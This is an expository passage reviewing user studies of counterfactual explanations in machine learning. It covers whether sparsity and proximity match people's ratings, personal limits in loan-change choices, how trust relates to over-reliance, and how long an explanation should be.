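Most papers on counterfactual methods report sparsity and proximity instead of people's ratings, so it would help to know whether these measures agree with the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person saw 12 of these, as tables with the changed features highlighted, and rated them for accuracy, clarity, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings and compared the average with seven automatic measures.

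Over all 85 explanations, neither sparsity nor proximity had a correlation with the ratings stronger than 0.1 in either direction. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) In the mushroom dataset, both measures had moderate to strong negative correlations with several of the ratings, but in the heart disease dataset, no measure had a significant correlation with any rating.

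Liedeker and colleagues read the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. However, participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the researchers don't report reversing it. If they didn't, a negative correlation means that explanations with more changes got better ratings. The averages suggest that they didn't, because clarity had the lowest average, 1.87, and it would be odd if clarity were the worst quality of such simple tables. But then the one significant correlation over all 85 explanations would mean that people disliked changed inputs that clearly belonged to the new class, which is also odd. The mushroom data therefore don't show whether people prefer short explanations.

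The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven measures. The predictions were usually worse than guessing the average rating each time. The example they describe in detail is satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where the best combination used three measures and explained 33% of the variation. Even that result may be partly luck, because they tried 127 combinations on only 25 explanations.

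Sparsity has no direction problem, but its overall correlation would be near zero either way. However, with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it could have missed a modest preference for shorter explanations.

### Changes that people refuse

Choudhury and colleagues asked people to choose between two ways of changing a refused loan application so that it would be approved. The imaginary applications had five features: income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested. In a pilot study, 20 online workers each compared 20 pairs. They chose the option with fewer changes in about 69% of cases and the one with the smaller standard distance in about 64%. Random choices would give 50% on either measure.

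The researchers also weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants preferred the option that was closer by these weights only 36% of the time. One participant would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, a preference the weights did not reflect.

The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. It had 41 participants, who each took part in two interviews of about an hour:

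1. In the first interview, the participant chose between two options in 25 imaginary refusals. A statistical model used these choices to estimate how hard that person considered each feature to change.
2. In the second interview, 15 new pairs set the closest option by standard distance against one that was closer by the person's own weights. Participants chose the latter 80% of the time.
3. In nine further cases, the interviewer made the preferred option harder step by step, for example by raising the required income from $5,500 to $6,000 and then $6,500. This continued until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both.

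The last step showed that people have limits beyond which they reject an option altogether, rather than just finding it less attractive. One participant would not consider any option that needed a credit score above 780, because reaching that score would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out a raise of more than 20%, since it would mean changing jobs.

This can rule out the shortest explanation. Suppose Cara will wait at most six months and save at most another £500. Both of her one-feature explanations, another year in the job or another £750 in savings, are useless to her. The change with the smallest Euclidean distance, about four more months in the job and another £480 in savings, involves two features but is within both limits.

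Choudhury and colleagues turned this into a two-stage model of choice, in which people first discard every option that exceeds one of their limits, then choose the closest remaining option by their own weights. The model predicted 27 of 32 cases correctly (84%), but the researchers acknowledge that they tested it on the same data that inspired it. The sample is also small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

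In the other 337 cases, at least one of the two options was unacceptable to the participant, so the weights played no role. The interviews were designed to find limits, and a real lender might offer milder options. Still, asking applicants for their limits before searching would probably improve a program more than measuring distance more precisely.

The study also tested whether people prefer rounded figures. Participants chose the rounded figure in 51% of cases and the exact one in 49%, and those who chose a rounded figure did so for reasons other than its roundness. One participant preferred "better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers". With only five features to consider, participants may not have found exact figures a burden.

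The pilot result for fewer changes may not hold generally. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima in which people's willingness to accept a suggested course of action did not correlate with its proximity or sparsity.

### More trust is not always a better decision

These choices had no consequences, because the participants only imagined being refused a loan and did not have to save money or wait a year. Ramon and colleagues also note that they did not measure whether people would accept a decision or trust the algorithm more. Evidence about which explanations people prefer can't establish that those explanations lead to better decisions.

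In a 2015 study, Adrian Bussone and colleagues examined software that advises clinicians. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary, very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, which means following the advice even when it is wrong. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but lowered trust.

Whether the extra trust is good depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 80 of 100 cases, and that a clinician who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision but one who rejects correct advice makes the wrong one. With a long explanation she follows 95% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and makes

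0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77

correct decisions. With a short one she follows 85% and makes 71. If the system is right in only 40 cases, the long explanation leads to 41 correct decisions and the short one to 43. In neither case does the explanation help her tell good advice from bad. An explanation that did would be valuable at any level of trust, and a rating of satisfaction can't detect it. The volunteers who read GPT-4's explanations of its own answers are a warning here, because they became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

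### Is there a right number of features?

The experiments don't support a fixed limit on the length of an explanation. Narayanan and colleagues tested lists of 2, 6 and 10 lines, Lage and colleagues tested 2, 5 and 10, and Ramon and colleagues compared explanations with three and six features. Both teams that timed people fitted linear models to their results, which can show that people take longer with each extra line but can't identify a length at which they suddenly fail.

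We can't get that point from the familiar estimate of seven items in short-term memory either, because participants in these studies could look at the explanation as often as they liked, just as an applicant can reread her letter. The memory limit would matter more for a decision explained over the telephone.

Expertise could make the best explanation shorter or longer. Experts know more of the terms and so need fewer definitions, but they may want more conditions before they are satisfied. Domnich found that people with medical or machine-learning experience rated explanations differently from other participants, while age and education made no significant difference. But most participants in these studies were members of the public, so we can't tell from them how many features a radiologist or a credit analyst should see.

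The effect of time pressure is also largely untested. Narayanan's and Lage's teams asked people to be quick but set no deadline, so people could take longer over a harder explanation and avoid mistakes. With a deadline, harder explanations might lead to more errors. People may also dislike long lists partly because online workers earn more per hour when they finish sooner, as Lage and colleagues point out.

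Even without a deadline, how much length matters depends on how many explanations someone reads. If the timings carried over, eight extra lines would take a reader between about 9 and 28 seconds. A clerk who checks 200 decisions a day would spend between half an hour and an hour and a half on them. An applicant who reads one letter would spend less than half a minute, which is worthwhile if one of those lines tells her that her years in the job also count.
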